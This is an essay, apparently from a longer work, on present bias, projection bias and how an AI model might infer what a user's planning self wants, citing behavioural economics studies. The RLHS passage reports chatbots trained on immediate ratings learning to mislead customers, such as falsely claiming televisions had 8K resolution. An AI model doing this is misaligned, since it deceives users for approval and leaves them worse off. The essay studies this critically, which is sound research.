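Between March and September, users' average rating of their own capability fell from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5. Among those aged 18 to 24, it fell by 0.27. Changes in how much they used Claude didn't explain the drop, and many young people start a course or a job in September. The study had no comparison group of people who didn't use Claude. Anthropic also wrote its own survey questions, when it could easily have used established ones, Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher at Rutgers, told Al Jazeera. Faisal also mentions a Harvard-led study in which daily AI users were 30 percent more likely to have moderate depression. Neither study can show whether AI use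 affects wellbeing or wellbeing affects AI use.

Users may also fail to notice what they have lost. Huxiu's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a Chinese account of the full study, reports that 15 percent of the 535 Claude users interviewed about their skills described at least one skill that had declined. Yet these people didn't rate their overall capability significantly lower than the others rated theirs. Anthropic suggests that they may count what they can do with AI as their own ability. If so, they would notice the loss only when they had to work without AI.

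### Is the later cost a sign of present bias?

Liu and colleagues call hint-giving chatbots and usage limits "band-aids" because AI makes it so tempting to hand over one's work. But their experiments don't show that participants gave in to temptation. Nobody's pay depended on how many problems they solved, so asking for the answers was a sensible way to earn about three dollars. Most participants would probably have made the same choice if asked a week earlier.

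Whether a loss of skill matters depends on what the skill is worth to the user. Someone who asks an assistant to fill in a tax form, for example, may be happy never to learn how. Suppose that doing a task herself takes effort that a user values at 8 and leaves her better at it, and that the assistant could do it equally well without any effort from her. If the improvement is worth 5 to her, both her selves want the assistant to do the task. If it is worth 12, both want her to do it herself. With a β of 0.83, they disagree only if it is worth between 8 and about 9.6. We can't tell which case people are in from a trial that measures how much skill they lose.

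If a user doesn't know about the later harm, her planner would also ask for the finished task, so the assistant has no conflict to settle. An honest warning might be enough to change her mind. Not knowing about the harm seems a likely explanation for the loneliness in Zhao and colleagues' study, since few people would expect a recipe from a chatbot to affect their social lives.

Asking users whether they are satisfied won't separate these explanations. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns*, an analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations, looked for exchanges in which the AI might take over a user's beliefs, values or decisions. It found that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 conversations, depending on the subject, had severe potential for this, and that users tended to view such exchanges favourably. In one of its examples, a user sends a confrontational message exactly as Claude drafted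 it and might later regret it.

Choosing the harder way in advance and then abandoning it would be better evidence of present bias. On Monday, researchers could tell students how quick answers affect later test scores and ask whether they want hints or answers for Thursday's homework. On Thursday, the students could switch. If the students are present-biased, many should switch from hints to answers, and few from answers to hints.

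Some students would switch because the homework was harder than they expected, so the researchers should also offer students the chance on Monday to lock in their choice. A student who wanted to allow for surprises would decline. One who feared temptation might accept, as many people did when they could limit their phone use. Naive students, who don't foresee the temptation, would also decline. To identify them, the researchers would have to ask every student on Monday to predict Thursday's choice, then compare the prediction with the actual choice.

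The trials with chatbots didn't do this. Liu and colleagues' participants chose between hints and answers only while they were working, and the students in Turkey didn't choose their version. In the Claude survey, 38 percent said they sometimes used AI out of habit rather than need, and 76 percent felt in control of how much they used it. By September, those who answered again agreed less strongly that they were in control. These answers suggest that some people use AI in ways their planners wouldn't choose, but people don't necessarily want to break a habit.

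In *Self-Regulated Personal Contracts as a Harm Reduction Approach to Generative AI* (2026), students in a university programming course wrote their own rules for using AI in the second week and revisited them after each of two midterm exams. Of 185 students, 21 (11 percent) reported that they valued their rules but abandoned them under pressure. One said this happened after starting an assignment "way too last minute".

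These students set a standard in advance and broke it at the moment of choice, as present bias predicts. But the course had no lock and no controlled comparison of earlier and later choices, and the figure depends on what students were willing to report. Also, the night before an assignment is due, handing it in may be worth more than the practice, even by the planner's standard. In that case the mistake was starting so late, and an assistant that refused to help that night would be correcting it at the wrong time.

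Another 23 students (13 percent) said they forgot about their rules, which were in an online document that the course required them to open only three times. Some asked for weekly check-ins or constant reminders. An assistant could keep the rules where students ask for help. When a student asked for an answer, it could show her the rules she had written and let her decide whether to make an exception. A record of those decisions would help to show how often students overrule their own plans, which the existing trials have not measured.

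## Do hot and cold states misjudge each other?

Present bias can make a person want one thing in advance and another at the moment of choice, but she may also fail to predict how she will feel. Someone who has just eaten finds it hard to imagine being hungry, and a hungry person finds it hard to imagine being full. The economist George Loewenstein calls this an empathy gap between hot states, such as hunger, anger or craving, and cold ones. He compares it to the difficulty of understanding other people.

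People in either state can misjudge what they will want in the other. After a huge dinner, a person in a cold state may say she will skip breakfast, then eat it as usual. A hungry shopper may fill her trolley with food she won't want once she has eaten. *Predicting Hunger* (Read and van Leeuwen, 1998) describes an experiment in which Loewenstein and two co-authors let people choose between a chocolate bar and the answers to a general knowledge quiz. People who chose before trying the questions were much more likely to take the chocolate than people who chose after the quiz had made them curious.

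An empathy gap is a mistake about what one will want, but a user can be present-biased and still know exactly how much she will want to see the film on Saturday. Read and van Leeuwen illustrate the difference with Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. He had no empathy gap, because he correctly predicted what he would want and chose to overrule it. A user who says "I will beg you for the film, and you should refuse" is doing the same, while one who bans late-night snacks because she can't imagine wanting any has an empathy gap.

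This is a problem for the long-run criterion, because setting β to 1 does nothing about a planner who misjudges how she will feel.

### Predicting one state from another

Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003), express the gap as a formula. They argue that people know in which direction their tastes will change but underestimate how far, and they call this error projection bias. In its simplest form:

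predicted utility = (1 − α) × true utility in the future state + α × utility in the present state

Here α (alpha) measures the strength of the bias. A person with an α of 0 predicts her tastes correctly, and one with an α of 1 assumes she will always feel as she does now.

Suppose a user has an α of 0.4, and a meal is worth 10 to her when she is hungry and 4 when she is full.

| State now | State when she would eat | True value then | Predicted value | Price | Decision | Result |
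|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Full | 4 | 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 10 = 6.4 | 5 | Orders it | Loses 1 |
| Full | Hungry | 10 | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6 | 8 | Bans it | Misses a gain of 2 |

An assistant that obeys the user when she is hungry buys a meal she will regret, while one that enforces the rule she made when full denies her a meal that would have been worth the money. She makes both mistakes, the order and the rule, without any present bias.

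The formula produces no error when the two states are the same. A hungry user who orders dinner to eat right away correctly judges how much she will enjoy it, though present bias may still lead her to neglect its later drawbacks.

A planner in a cold state can also be too lenient. In American survey data that Loewenstein and colleagues cite, only 15 percent of high school students who smoked occasionally thought they might be smoking in five years, but 42 percent were. They may have underestimated how much they would come to crave cigarettes. But among heavy smokers, who already knew the craving, 68 percent expected to still be smoking and 80 percent were, so general optimism about self-control probably explains part of the error.

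People can't be aware of projection bias in a prediction they are making, because they would then correct it. But they can know that they tend to make such mistakes, as people who avoid the supermarket on an empty stomach do. A user could ask her assistant not to accept grocery orders just before dinner. This restricts when she can order but not what she can buy, so she can set the limit without knowing how hunger will feel.

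### Snacks chosen a week ahead

The snack experiment that Strack and Taubinsky reproduced with imaginary people also tested whether hunger distorts planning. Read and van Leeuwen offered 200 employees of firms in Amsterdam a free snack, either fruit or something less healthy (chocolate bars, crisps or coated nuts), to be delivered in one week. Each person chose either straight after lunch, when most people are full, or late in the afternoon, when most are hungry, and was told at which of these times the snack would arrive. Each of the four combinations of choosing time and delivery time had 50 people.

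| When they chose | Unhealthy choices for a hungry moment | Unhealthy choices for a full moment |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Full | 56% | 26% |

People allowed for their future hunger, but their present hunger also affected what they chose. Being hungry when choosing raised the share of unhealthy choices by 22 percentage points among those who would receive the snack when hungry, and by 16 points among those who would receive it when full.

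Loewenstein and colleagues suggest taking people's true preferences from the groups whose state would be the same at both times. By that measure, the true difference between hungry and full people is 52 points. People who were full moved only 30 points towards the choices of hungry people, an error of 22 points, and people who were hungry moved 36 points in the other direction, an error of 16. These errors correspond to an α of about 0.4 when people predict hunger and 0.3 when they predict being full. The figures are rough, because the share of people who choose chocolate doesn't measure how much anyone enjoys it. Read and van Leeuwen give 30 and 36 points as the sizes of the empathy gaps, but those numbers measure how far people adjusted.

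A week later, the researchers let everyone choose again. Among people who were hungry both times, unhealthy choices rose from 78 to about 92 percent. Present bias can explain that rise, but a failure to imagine hunger can't. The share rose much more, from 56 to about 88 percent, among those who had planned after lunch and received their snack when hungry, probably because both errors contributed. An assistant that saw its user choose fruit after lunch and crisps at five o'clock would therefore overestimate her present bias if it ignored the change in her hunger.

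The experiment has weaknesses. The researchers relied on the time of day to make people hungry, but people are also tired late in the afternoon. Hunger also seems to make people less patient, even about things they can't eat. The stakes were low too, since the choice was only about a free snack.

A clinic study that Loewenstein and colleagues describe found a similar effect with a much stronger drive. Heroin addicts who had come for a dose of buprenorphine, a substitute drug, chose between an extra dose and extra cash, to be received at a visit five days later. Those who chose just before taking their current dose valued the extra one almost twice as highly as those who chose just after. Both groups were choosing for the same future visit, so the difference came from how they felt when asked.

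### Coats and cars

Projection bias can do more harm when a purchase lasts. Suppose a winter coat will last 100 days, half of them cold. It is worth 4 to the user on a cold day and nothing on a warm one, so its true value is 200. It costs 240, so she shouldn't buy it.

With an α of 0.4, she overestimates the coat's value when the weather is cold. She correctly expects it to be worth 4 on each cold day, but she expects 1.6 on each warm day, for a total of 280. On a warm day, she expects only 2.4 from each cold day and nothing from warm days, for a total of 120. She would therefore buy the coat on a cold day but not on a warm one.

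These errors don't cancel out if she can shop on many days. She can still buy a coat she wrongly passed up, but she can't easily undo a mistaken purchase. If half of days are cold and she looks at the coat on three randomly chosen days, the chance that at least one is cold is seven in eight, and one cold day is enough for her to buy it. Loewenstein and colleagues argue that this explains impulse purchases of durable goods better than present bias does, because most of a coat's benefit comes long after the day she buys it.

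If people overvalue winter clothes on cold days, they should later return more of what they ordered on those days, as Bushong (2025) explains in *Behavioral Economics*, a set of lecture slides. Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007), in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, found this pattern in catalogue orders of cold-weather items. Customers were 3.95 percent more likely to return an item if the temperature was 30°F lower on the day they ordered it.

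The effect is small. If customers normally returned 100 of every 1,000 items, they would return about 104. But some mistakes may not lead to returns, because people grow attached to things they own without expecting to. In an experiment by Loewenstein and Adler, students at Carnegie Mellon University predicted that they would sell a mug for an average of $3.73. Once they had the mug, they wanted $5.40. A user who ordered a coat knowing she could return it might similarly find that she no longer wanted to.

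Busse, Pope and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases*, looked for the same bias in more than 40 million vehicle transactions. Buyers were more likely to choose a convertible in warm, sunny weather and a four-wheel drive in cold or snowy weather. A car lasts for years, so the weather on the day of purchase should matter little. But the data don't show that buyers mispredicted their tastes, because sunshine may instead have drawn their attention to the folding roof, an effect psychologists call salience. Waiting for a different day would help with either problem, but the explanation matters if an assistant is estimating how badly its user predicts her own feelings.

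Projection bias may also explain some of the gym contracts described earlier. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that people join on a day when they feel enthusiastic about exercise and assume the feeling will last. They concede that this doesn't explain why members were so slow to cancel, which fits naive present bias better.

### Planning work while rested

Fatigue creates a similar problem for the user with the report, because she makes her plan before she has done any of the work. In *Failures in Forecasting*, Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch (2023) paid people to do a tedious task. Some workers completed five units and others twenty before saying how much more they would do for extra pay. The tired workers were willing to do less. Another group, who had done only five units, predicted how much they would be willing to do once they were tired, and overestimated it by about 30 percent.

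People made larger errors about strangers. After doing five units of the task, they overestimated how much tired workers would do by about 50 percent. After doing twenty, they underestimated how much fresh workers would do by about 21 percent.

Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch estimate that about half of the fresh participants' error about tired strangers came from not knowing how unpleasant the task would become. But ignorance can't explain why people got worse at predicting the behaviour of fresh workers after doing more work themselves. Their first guesses, made while they were fresh, were accurate on average. After more work, they lowered their guesses by about 19 percent, although they knew more about the task.

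In the seven-week experiment that produced a β of 0.83, Augenblick and Rabin also found signs of projection bias. Participants chose 4 to 12 percent fewer tasks when they decided just after a session of work than when they decided just before it. This effect was broadly similar in size to that of present bias in the same experiment.

People who plan work while rested may commit to too much of it. Kaufmann (2022), in *Projection bias in effort choices*, models a person who starts each day with an ambitious plan and cuts it back as she tires. If additional effort brings less and less benefit, she ends up working the right amount when she can change her plan, but takes on too much when she commits in advance.

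A simpler example, in which every hour of work is equally useful, shows the danger. Suppose each hour spent on the report is worth 5.5 to the user. In the same units, the first hour takes 1 of effort, the second 2, the third 3 and so on. She has no present bias, but her α is 0.4. Before starting, she expects the eighth hour to take 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 1 = 5.2 of effort, so she plans to work for eight hours. On her own, she stops after five, because the sixth would take 6, and her net gain is 12.5. An assistant that held her to eight hours would reduce that gain to 8. The three-hour minimum suggested earlier would do no harm here, and it would still protect her if she were present-biased.

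The result is different for work that is useful only if she finishes it. Kaufmann finds that when each further bit of effort brings more benefit than the last, a person with projection bias may repeatedly start while rested and give up when tired. If half a report is worthless, an assistant that lets her stop at any time may let her waste several Saturdays.

### What people learn from being in pain

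Projection bias gives no reason to think that the cold judgement is the reliable one, although the terms "hot" and "cold" may suggest it. A person in pain knows what the pain is like, while someone who isn't has to imagine it. Read and van Leeuwen cite an experiment in which people who had not put a hand in ice-cold water greatly underestimated how much it would hurt. This strengthens the case for listening to Schelling's patient, who begs her surgeons to stop an operation she had asked them to finish.

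Decisions about medical treatment raise the same difficulty. In a 1988 study that Loewenstein and colleagues cite, researchers asked people whether they would accept a gruelling course of chemotherapy to live three months longer. Ten percent of healthy people said yes, compared with 42 percent of cancer patients. One natural interpretation is that people value a day of life more when death is near, and healthy people don't foresee how much more. If so, someone who writes medical instructions while healthy may refuse treatment she would later want.

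The two groups in that study were different people, so they might have disagreed for other reasons. A study of people waiting for kidney transplants avoids this problem because the researchers questioned the same patients twice. A year later, patients who did not get a transplant reported a better quality of life than they had predicted for that outcome, while those who did get one reported a worse quality of life than they had predicted.

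But a patient's answer can also change within hours. Among 168 cancer patients receiving end-of-life care, the will to live varied by an average of 30 percent over twelve hours and by more than 60 percent over a month. Even an answer that accurately reports how a patient feels that evening may therefore be a poor guide to what she will want next week.

It matters when the user will experience the consequences of her choice. An exhausted user knows better than she did on Sunday how hard it would be to work this Saturday morning, but she is less able to judge how she will feel on Monday about the missed deadline. A furious user who dictates a letter of resignation knows how angry she is, but most of the consequences will come after the anger has passed.

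### Asking at the right time

The most direct remedy is to ask the user while she is in the state she will be in when the decision takes effect. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch recommend this for people who forecast the behaviour of others. An assistant could ask at five o'clock on Thursday, when its user is hungry, what snack she would like at five o'clock the following Thursday. Projection bias shouldn't distort her answer much because she is already hungry, and present bias shouldn't because the snack is a week away. In Amsterdam, people who chose under these conditions asked for unhealthy snacks 78 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for people who were asked after lunch to plan a snack for a time when they would be hungry. An assistant that trusted the after-lunch plans would have brought fruit to many people who would have asked for something unhealthy if they had planned while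 hungry.

This won't work for a coat, which the user will own in all weathers. The assistant could instead ask her on several days what the coat is worth to her and average her answers. In the earlier example, she would say 280 on cold days and 120 on warm ones, which average to 200, the true value. The method requires a fair mix of cold and warm days. The assistant must also wait for all her answers, because buying the coat the first time she says yes would repeat her mistake.

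For decisions that are hard to reverse, a delay may be enough. Many American states require couples to wait before they marry or divorce, and cooling-off laws let consumers cancel certain purchases within a few days. Loewenstein and colleagues point out that cooling-off laws also give sellers less reason to stir up temporary enthusiasm in customers. An assistant can improve on these laws by waiting before it places an order, since the user won't yet have grown attached to the goods. It could also hold an angry email overnight. But it would be pointless to delay a dinner order until the user is no longer hungry.

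The assistant could also remind her of what she chose in the same state before and how it turned out. For example, it might mention that she threw away a third of the food the last four times she ordered groceries before dinner. Asking people to think harder about how they will adapt can help. In one study, it brought healthy people's predictions about life with an illness closer to what patients reported. But experience alone doesn't cure the bias, since people have been hungry thousands of times and still misjudge it. A record of how she judged her past choices is probably more useful than another attempt to imagine the feeling, although it can be hard to work out what she wants from her past behaviour.

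These methods also apply to limits the user has already set. Suppose she has banned late snacks. If she is hungry one evening and still wants the ban for the following week, she is probably like Ulysses, and the assistant has good reason to enforce it. If she wants to drop the ban even for next week, she may have misjudged her hunger when she set it. The same test would be a mistake for a smoker trying to quit, because much of the benefit comes after the craving has faded. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that a person with a strong craving expects it to last and may see little point in trying to quit, while one with a weak craving may make a painful attempt that fails when the craving returns. An assistant should therefore ask the smoker about her rule at several levels of craving before agreeing to drop it.

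## Can an assistant infer what the planner wants?

An assistant that has watched its user for months might try to infer what she wants from what she does. All three positions require some such knowledge. To serve the planner, the assistant must know what the planner wants when she hasn't said. To enforce a limit, it must recognise the exceptions she would allow. Even an assistant that obeys her latest request should first find out whether the request is based on a false belief, so that it can warn her. In each case it must tell an impulse from a considered change of mind, and the two can look exactly alike.

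### Passing the doughnut shop

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring what people want from what they do. The usual method assumes that people do what they most want, apart from random slips, so it infers that someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit simply likes smoking. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) developed a method that allows for temptation and false beliefs.

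Their example is a small map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. Alice takes the shortest route to the café, but it passes one of the doughnut shops and she stops there instead. If she had wanted a doughnut all along, she would have gone to the other branch, which was nearer. Her route makes sense if she is a naive hyperbolic discounter who set out for the café and didn't foresee the temptation. Beth has similar tastes but is sophisticated, meaning she foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the doughnut shops.

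Suppose a doughnut is worth 6 to Alice, the café is worth 12, and she divides the value of anything d minutes away by 1 + d. The nearest doughnut shop is 3 minutes away, a second one on the way to the café is 4 minutes away, and the café is 6 minutes away. At the start, she values the café at 12/7 = 1.7 and the nearest doughnut at 6/4 = 1.5, so she heads for the café. At the door of the second doughnut shop, she values the doughnut at 6 and the café, now 2 minutes away, at 12/3 = 4, so she goes in. She would do the same if the café were worth anything between 10.5 and 18 to her. Below that range she would have gone to the nearest doughnut shop, and above it she would have walked past the second one.

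Evans and colleagues repeat this kind of calculation for many possible people, who differ in their tastes, beliefs, discounting, foresight and tendency to slip at random. They weight each possible person by how likely she would be to take the observed route, which produces a range of explanations, each with a probability.

In one test, a person ate doughnuts on two trips out of three and reached the café once, by a detour like Beth's. Counting her choices would suggest she prefers doughnuts, but the method gave a 59 percent probability that she prefers the café, because the detour is hard to explain otherwise. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54 percent agreed, with a margin of error of 7 points, so they were almost evenly divided.

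Judges' explanations depended heavily on what they already knew. In another experiment, 120 people had seen earlier trips to the café and knew that the walker had accurate information. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. Two smaller groups saw only one trip, without this background, and explained it in their own words. They more often wrote that the walker didn't know about the nearer doughnut shop, preferred the other one, or had expected the noodle shop to be open. The method also ranked temptation below such explanations, because temptation explains the route only if the walker's tastes fall within a narrow range. An assistant that has seen one postponed Saturday has similarly little information.

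### Many explanations for one choice

Evans and colleagues could infer what a person wants because they decided beforehand which biases she might have. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that without such assumptions, behaviour alone doesn't reveal what she wants. The paper treats behaviour as the product of her wants and a decision rule, which includes all her biases and turns wants into actions. It proves that for any behaviour and any set of wants, some decision rule connects the two, because one possible rule is to act in exactly that way whatever one wants. Watching her for longer doesn't help, since the result holds even for an observer who knows what she would do in every situation.

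The simplest explanation of a user's behaviour may not reveal what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the explanation, and they find that this measure favours absurd explanations. The user who plans her report on Sunday and sees a film on Saturday might want nothing at all, want at every moment exactly what she does at that moment, or want the opposite of what she does and be perfectly incompetent. None of these explanations takes much longer to write down than a description of her behaviour. A believable explanation is longer because it must also specify how strong her biases are and when they operate.

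A less absurd rival explanation is Bernheim's suggestion that Sunday's plan is the mistake. To choose between that explanation and present bias, an assistant needs beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. The long-run criterion is one of these. People agree fairly often about each other's motives, so they must share many such assumptions, but they can't have learned them from observation alone.

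Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, 2019) imagine a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A system that could explain her behaviour only by hyperbolic discounting might conclude that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete her draft so that she can do it again.

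Shah and colleagues therefore had a neural network learn the decision rule from data. They simulated twelve kinds of people, including naive and sophisticated discounters, moving around small maps. The system inferred what each person wanted, and the researchers measured how much of the possible reward a plan based on that inference would give that person.

| How the system modelled people's decisions | Average share of the possible reward |
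|---|---|
| Assumed they were perfectly rational | 67% |
| Assumed they were rational apart from random slips | 80% |
| Learned the rule from cases where it knew their wants | 90% |
| Learned the rule, starting from near-rationality | 86% |
| Learned the rule with no starting assumption | 3% |

The last version predicted behaviour best. For naive discounters, it correctly predicted 71 percent of moves on new maps, compared with 62 percent for the version that started from near-rationality. An assistant could likewise predict every postponement without being able to infer whether postponing left its user better off.

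The network that learned the rule planned less accurately than an exact calculation. When the simulated person was perfectly rational, an exact method recovered 98 percent of the reward and the network about 87 percent. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning people's biases. Networks have improved greatly since 2019, but Armstrong and Mindermann's proof applies to a system of any ability. Today's language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people usually want, which gives them some of the missing assumptions. They may also rely on their own opinions, as the models that voted as trustees seemed to do.

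### Waiting for an easier day

A user who puts off a task until the deadline may be present-biased, or she may have been waiting for a day when the task would be easier. Suppose she must write her report on one of two Saturdays. On each, the work takes either 1 or 7 units of effort, with equal probability, and she finds out which only that morning. Without present bias, she works on the first Saturday if the report would take 1 unit and waits if it would take 7, because it will take 4 on average the next week. With a β of 1/2, that 4 feels like 2, so she makes the same choices. Her planner agrees with her when she waits, and an assistant that refused to move the report then would make her spend 3 more units of effort on average.

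Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, show how general this problem is. In one example, two people have thirty days to pay a parking fine, and the trouble of paying varies from day to day. One has no present bias, while the other has a β of 0.8 and a slightly different distribution of good and bad days. On any given day, their chances of paying, if they haven't already, differ by less than half a percentage point. On the last day, the chance is about 73 percent for both.

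Heidhues and Strack also imagine an economist who estimates β for someone with no present bias (β = 1). He knows exactly how likely she is to finish a task in each of five periods, and the average and spread of her daily costs and benefits, but he has to guess the shape of their distribution. If he assumes a normal distribution, he estimates a β of about 0.82. If he assumes another common distribution, he gets 0.56. In general, people in this model become more likely to finish as the deadline approaches, and Heidhues and Strack prove that any such pattern is compatible with any β.

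Changed plans are no easier to interpret. Strack and Taubinsky consider someone who plans to split some work equally between two dates but on average does only 45 percent of it on the first. Her β could be 0.15 or more than 8, depending on when we assume she learns how hard the work will be. They also report that stable individual differences explain only a small part of the variation in how people revise their choices. A user's record of postponements may therefore reflect her circumstances at the time more than her character.

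### When more use means less benefit

Video and social media companies infer what people like from how long they watch or scroll. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how this can go wrong even for a company that wants to please its users. They compare such a company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping the host would take it away.

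In their model, each user has a reflective system and an impulsive one. The reflective system decides whether to open the site. It gets a benefit v from each item it views, and after each one it wants to continue with probability q. Once it has had enough, further items bring it no benefit. But with probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive system, which moves on to the next before the reflective system can decide to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness". Each item also takes time that is worth W to the user elsewhere. Her expected net benefit from a visit is

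(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term is what she gains from the items she wanted, and the second is the time she loses on the rest. She views 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p) items on average. Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 1/2, so that she wants two items per visit.

| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed | Items she didn't want | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
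| 0.8 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A company that made its content more moreish would see viewing rise steadily until its users suddenly quit. The level of moreishness that maximises viewing leaves the user no better off than if she had never opened the site. Long visits can also be a good sign. If p is 0 and q rises to 5/6, she again views six items, but she wants all of them and gains 12. The company can't tell from the length of her visits which case applies.

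The model counts only the reflective system's benefits, so it favors the planner by assumption. But it also suggests ways for a company to learn more about what the planner wants. The company could ask people how long they want to spend on the site and compare their answers with how long they stay. It could also insert a break, which gives the reflective system a chance to end the visit. If many people leave at the break, the content is probably moreish. An assistant could pause in the same way after a long conversation instead of ending each answer with an offer to do more.

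### Ratings given in hindsight

Developers also train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare or score a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. If people rate a conversation as soon as it ends, the ratings come from the momentary chooser, who knows how helpful the advice sounded but not how it turned out.

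Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested how training on immediate ratings affected chatbots that advised customers about shopping, restaurants and courses. Another language model played the customers and rated the advice. As training went on, the customers' satisfaction rose while their actual benefit fell. One chatbot learned to tell a customer who wanted an 8K television that two sets had that resolution, when neither did.

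Liang and colleagues propose instead to simulate what happens after the customer decides, and to show the rater this outcome before asking for a score. The simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot can't improve its score by raising false hopes. They then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people shopping for items with features the researchers had specified. Participants rated the chatbot once after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the item met the requirement.

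| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating on the spot (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received nearly the same on-the-spot ratings, although one was much more useful. But the first chatbot's customers were misinformed rather than tempted, and someone without present bias (β = 1) would have been misled too. The researchers also knew what each customer needed because they had chosen it themselves, and nobody can give an assistant that information about a user's Saturday.

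Using hindsight ratings to correct for present bias would also raise the problem with regret described earlier. A user who rates the assistant on Sunday, after watching the film but before writing the report, may score it too low for moving the report. Training on such ratings would replace Saturday's bias with Sunday's. Asking her after she had finished both the film and the report would be fairer, if she could still remember them well enough.

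### What to ask the user

An assistant can ask the user questions as well as watch her. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof covers her answers too, because speaking is a kind of behaviour and she might mean the opposite of what she says. But few people would object to an assistant that assumed she roughly meant what she said.

A stated plan is more informative if it comes with a reason. Suppose a user says she wants to finish a report because her manager needs it on Monday. If the manager later extends the deadline, the assistant can see why she might sensibly change her mind. If the deadline is the same, the assistant can ask what else has changed.

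A choice made in advance is even more useful if it covers specific circumstances. The assistant could ask the user on Sunday, "If you feel fine on Saturday but there's a good film on, should I still keep the day free for the report?" Suppose she says yes, and on Saturday she feels fine but wants to see a good film instead. The film isn't new information that could justify changing the plan, because she already took it into account. Her change of mind is strong evidence of present bias but not proof, since she may have misjudged how much she would want to see the film.

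Repeated questions can separate present bias from ordinary good and bad days. Strack and Taubinsky show that β can be estimated if the person's choices involve something she values equally when planning and when choosing, such as money she will receive much later. For example, the assistant could ask each Sunday how much money, paid in three months, would make it worth giving up her free Saturday, then ask again on Saturday morning. If she has no present bias, her Saturday answers should vary but have the same average as her Sunday ones. If she asks for $60 on Sundays and an average of $120 on Saturdays, her β is about 1/2. This method takes many weeks and can't show whether she is biased on a particular Saturday, because it measures only her average bias.

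Heidhues and Strack consider a similar question, asking how much the user would pay at each stage to be rid of a task. The value of waiting for an easier day falls quickly as the deadline approaches, because fewer days remain, while the effect of impatience fades more slowly. In their five-period example, the answers are almost useless for estimating β, but with twenty periods they allow a precise estimate if δ is already known.

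Asking so often may itself change what she wants. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often form preferences only when asked about them, and that the wording and order of questions affect the result. A user who has to put a price on her free Saturday every week may start to resent the report more because of the question. The assistant could ask only about decisions that matter and vary how it asks. If her answers depend mostly on the wording, she probably has no settled preference to discover.

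## Can the planner be wrong? Regret over too much self-control

An assistant that knew exactly what its user's planner wanted could still serve her badly, because a plan can be too strict. Marketing researchers call excessive self-control hyperopia, after the medical term for long-sightedness. A hyperopic person forgoes pleasures so habitually that she later regrets it.

An assistant might have two users who never go on holiday. The first books a trip every March and cancels it every June because work is busy. Her planner wants the holiday and her momentary chooser refuses it, so an assistant that served the planner would try to keep the booking. The second never books anything. Her planner and chooser agree, so an assistant that served either would help her work through the summer. Setting β to 1 changes nothing for her, because she never reverses a plan. If she later regrets those summers,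 the long-run criterion will not have identified her overwork as a problem.

Hyperopia is probably rarer than overindulgence and usually less harmful, since skipping too many desserts does less damage than smoking. But an assistant that treated every wish for leisure as a lapse in self-control would make hyperopia worse.

### Choosing the massage over the money

Kivetz and Simonson (2002), in *Self-Control for the Righteous*, asked airport travellers which of two prizes they would want if they won a lottery. One was a luxury, such as a massage or a cruise, and the other was cash worth at least as much. A winner could use the cash to buy the luxury, so the cash should be the better prize. Yet across 15 versions of the question, the median share who chose the luxury was 24 percent.

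Careless answers could explain some of this, so another experiment included a practical prize for comparison. In one group, 25 percent of people chose a $70 massage or facial over $80 in cash. In another, only 9 percent chose $70 of grocery credit over the cash. But when a third group chose between the massage or facial and the groceries, 63 percent took the groceries. Kivetz and Simonson's explanation is that people expect to spend cash on necessities, and choose the massage to stop themselves from doing so. Of 40 women who chose a spa treatment over cash in a hypothetical lottery, 83 percent gave a reason of this kind, including one who wrote that the cash "would end up going into the rent".

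The massage is therefore a commitment device that binds a person to enjoy herself. Women also chose it more often when the draw was further away. In a real lottery, 18 percent chose the spa treatment over a slightly larger cash prize when the draw was a week away, and 36 percent did when it was 14 weeks away. Hypothetical lotteries showed smaller differences in the same direction, none statistically significant.

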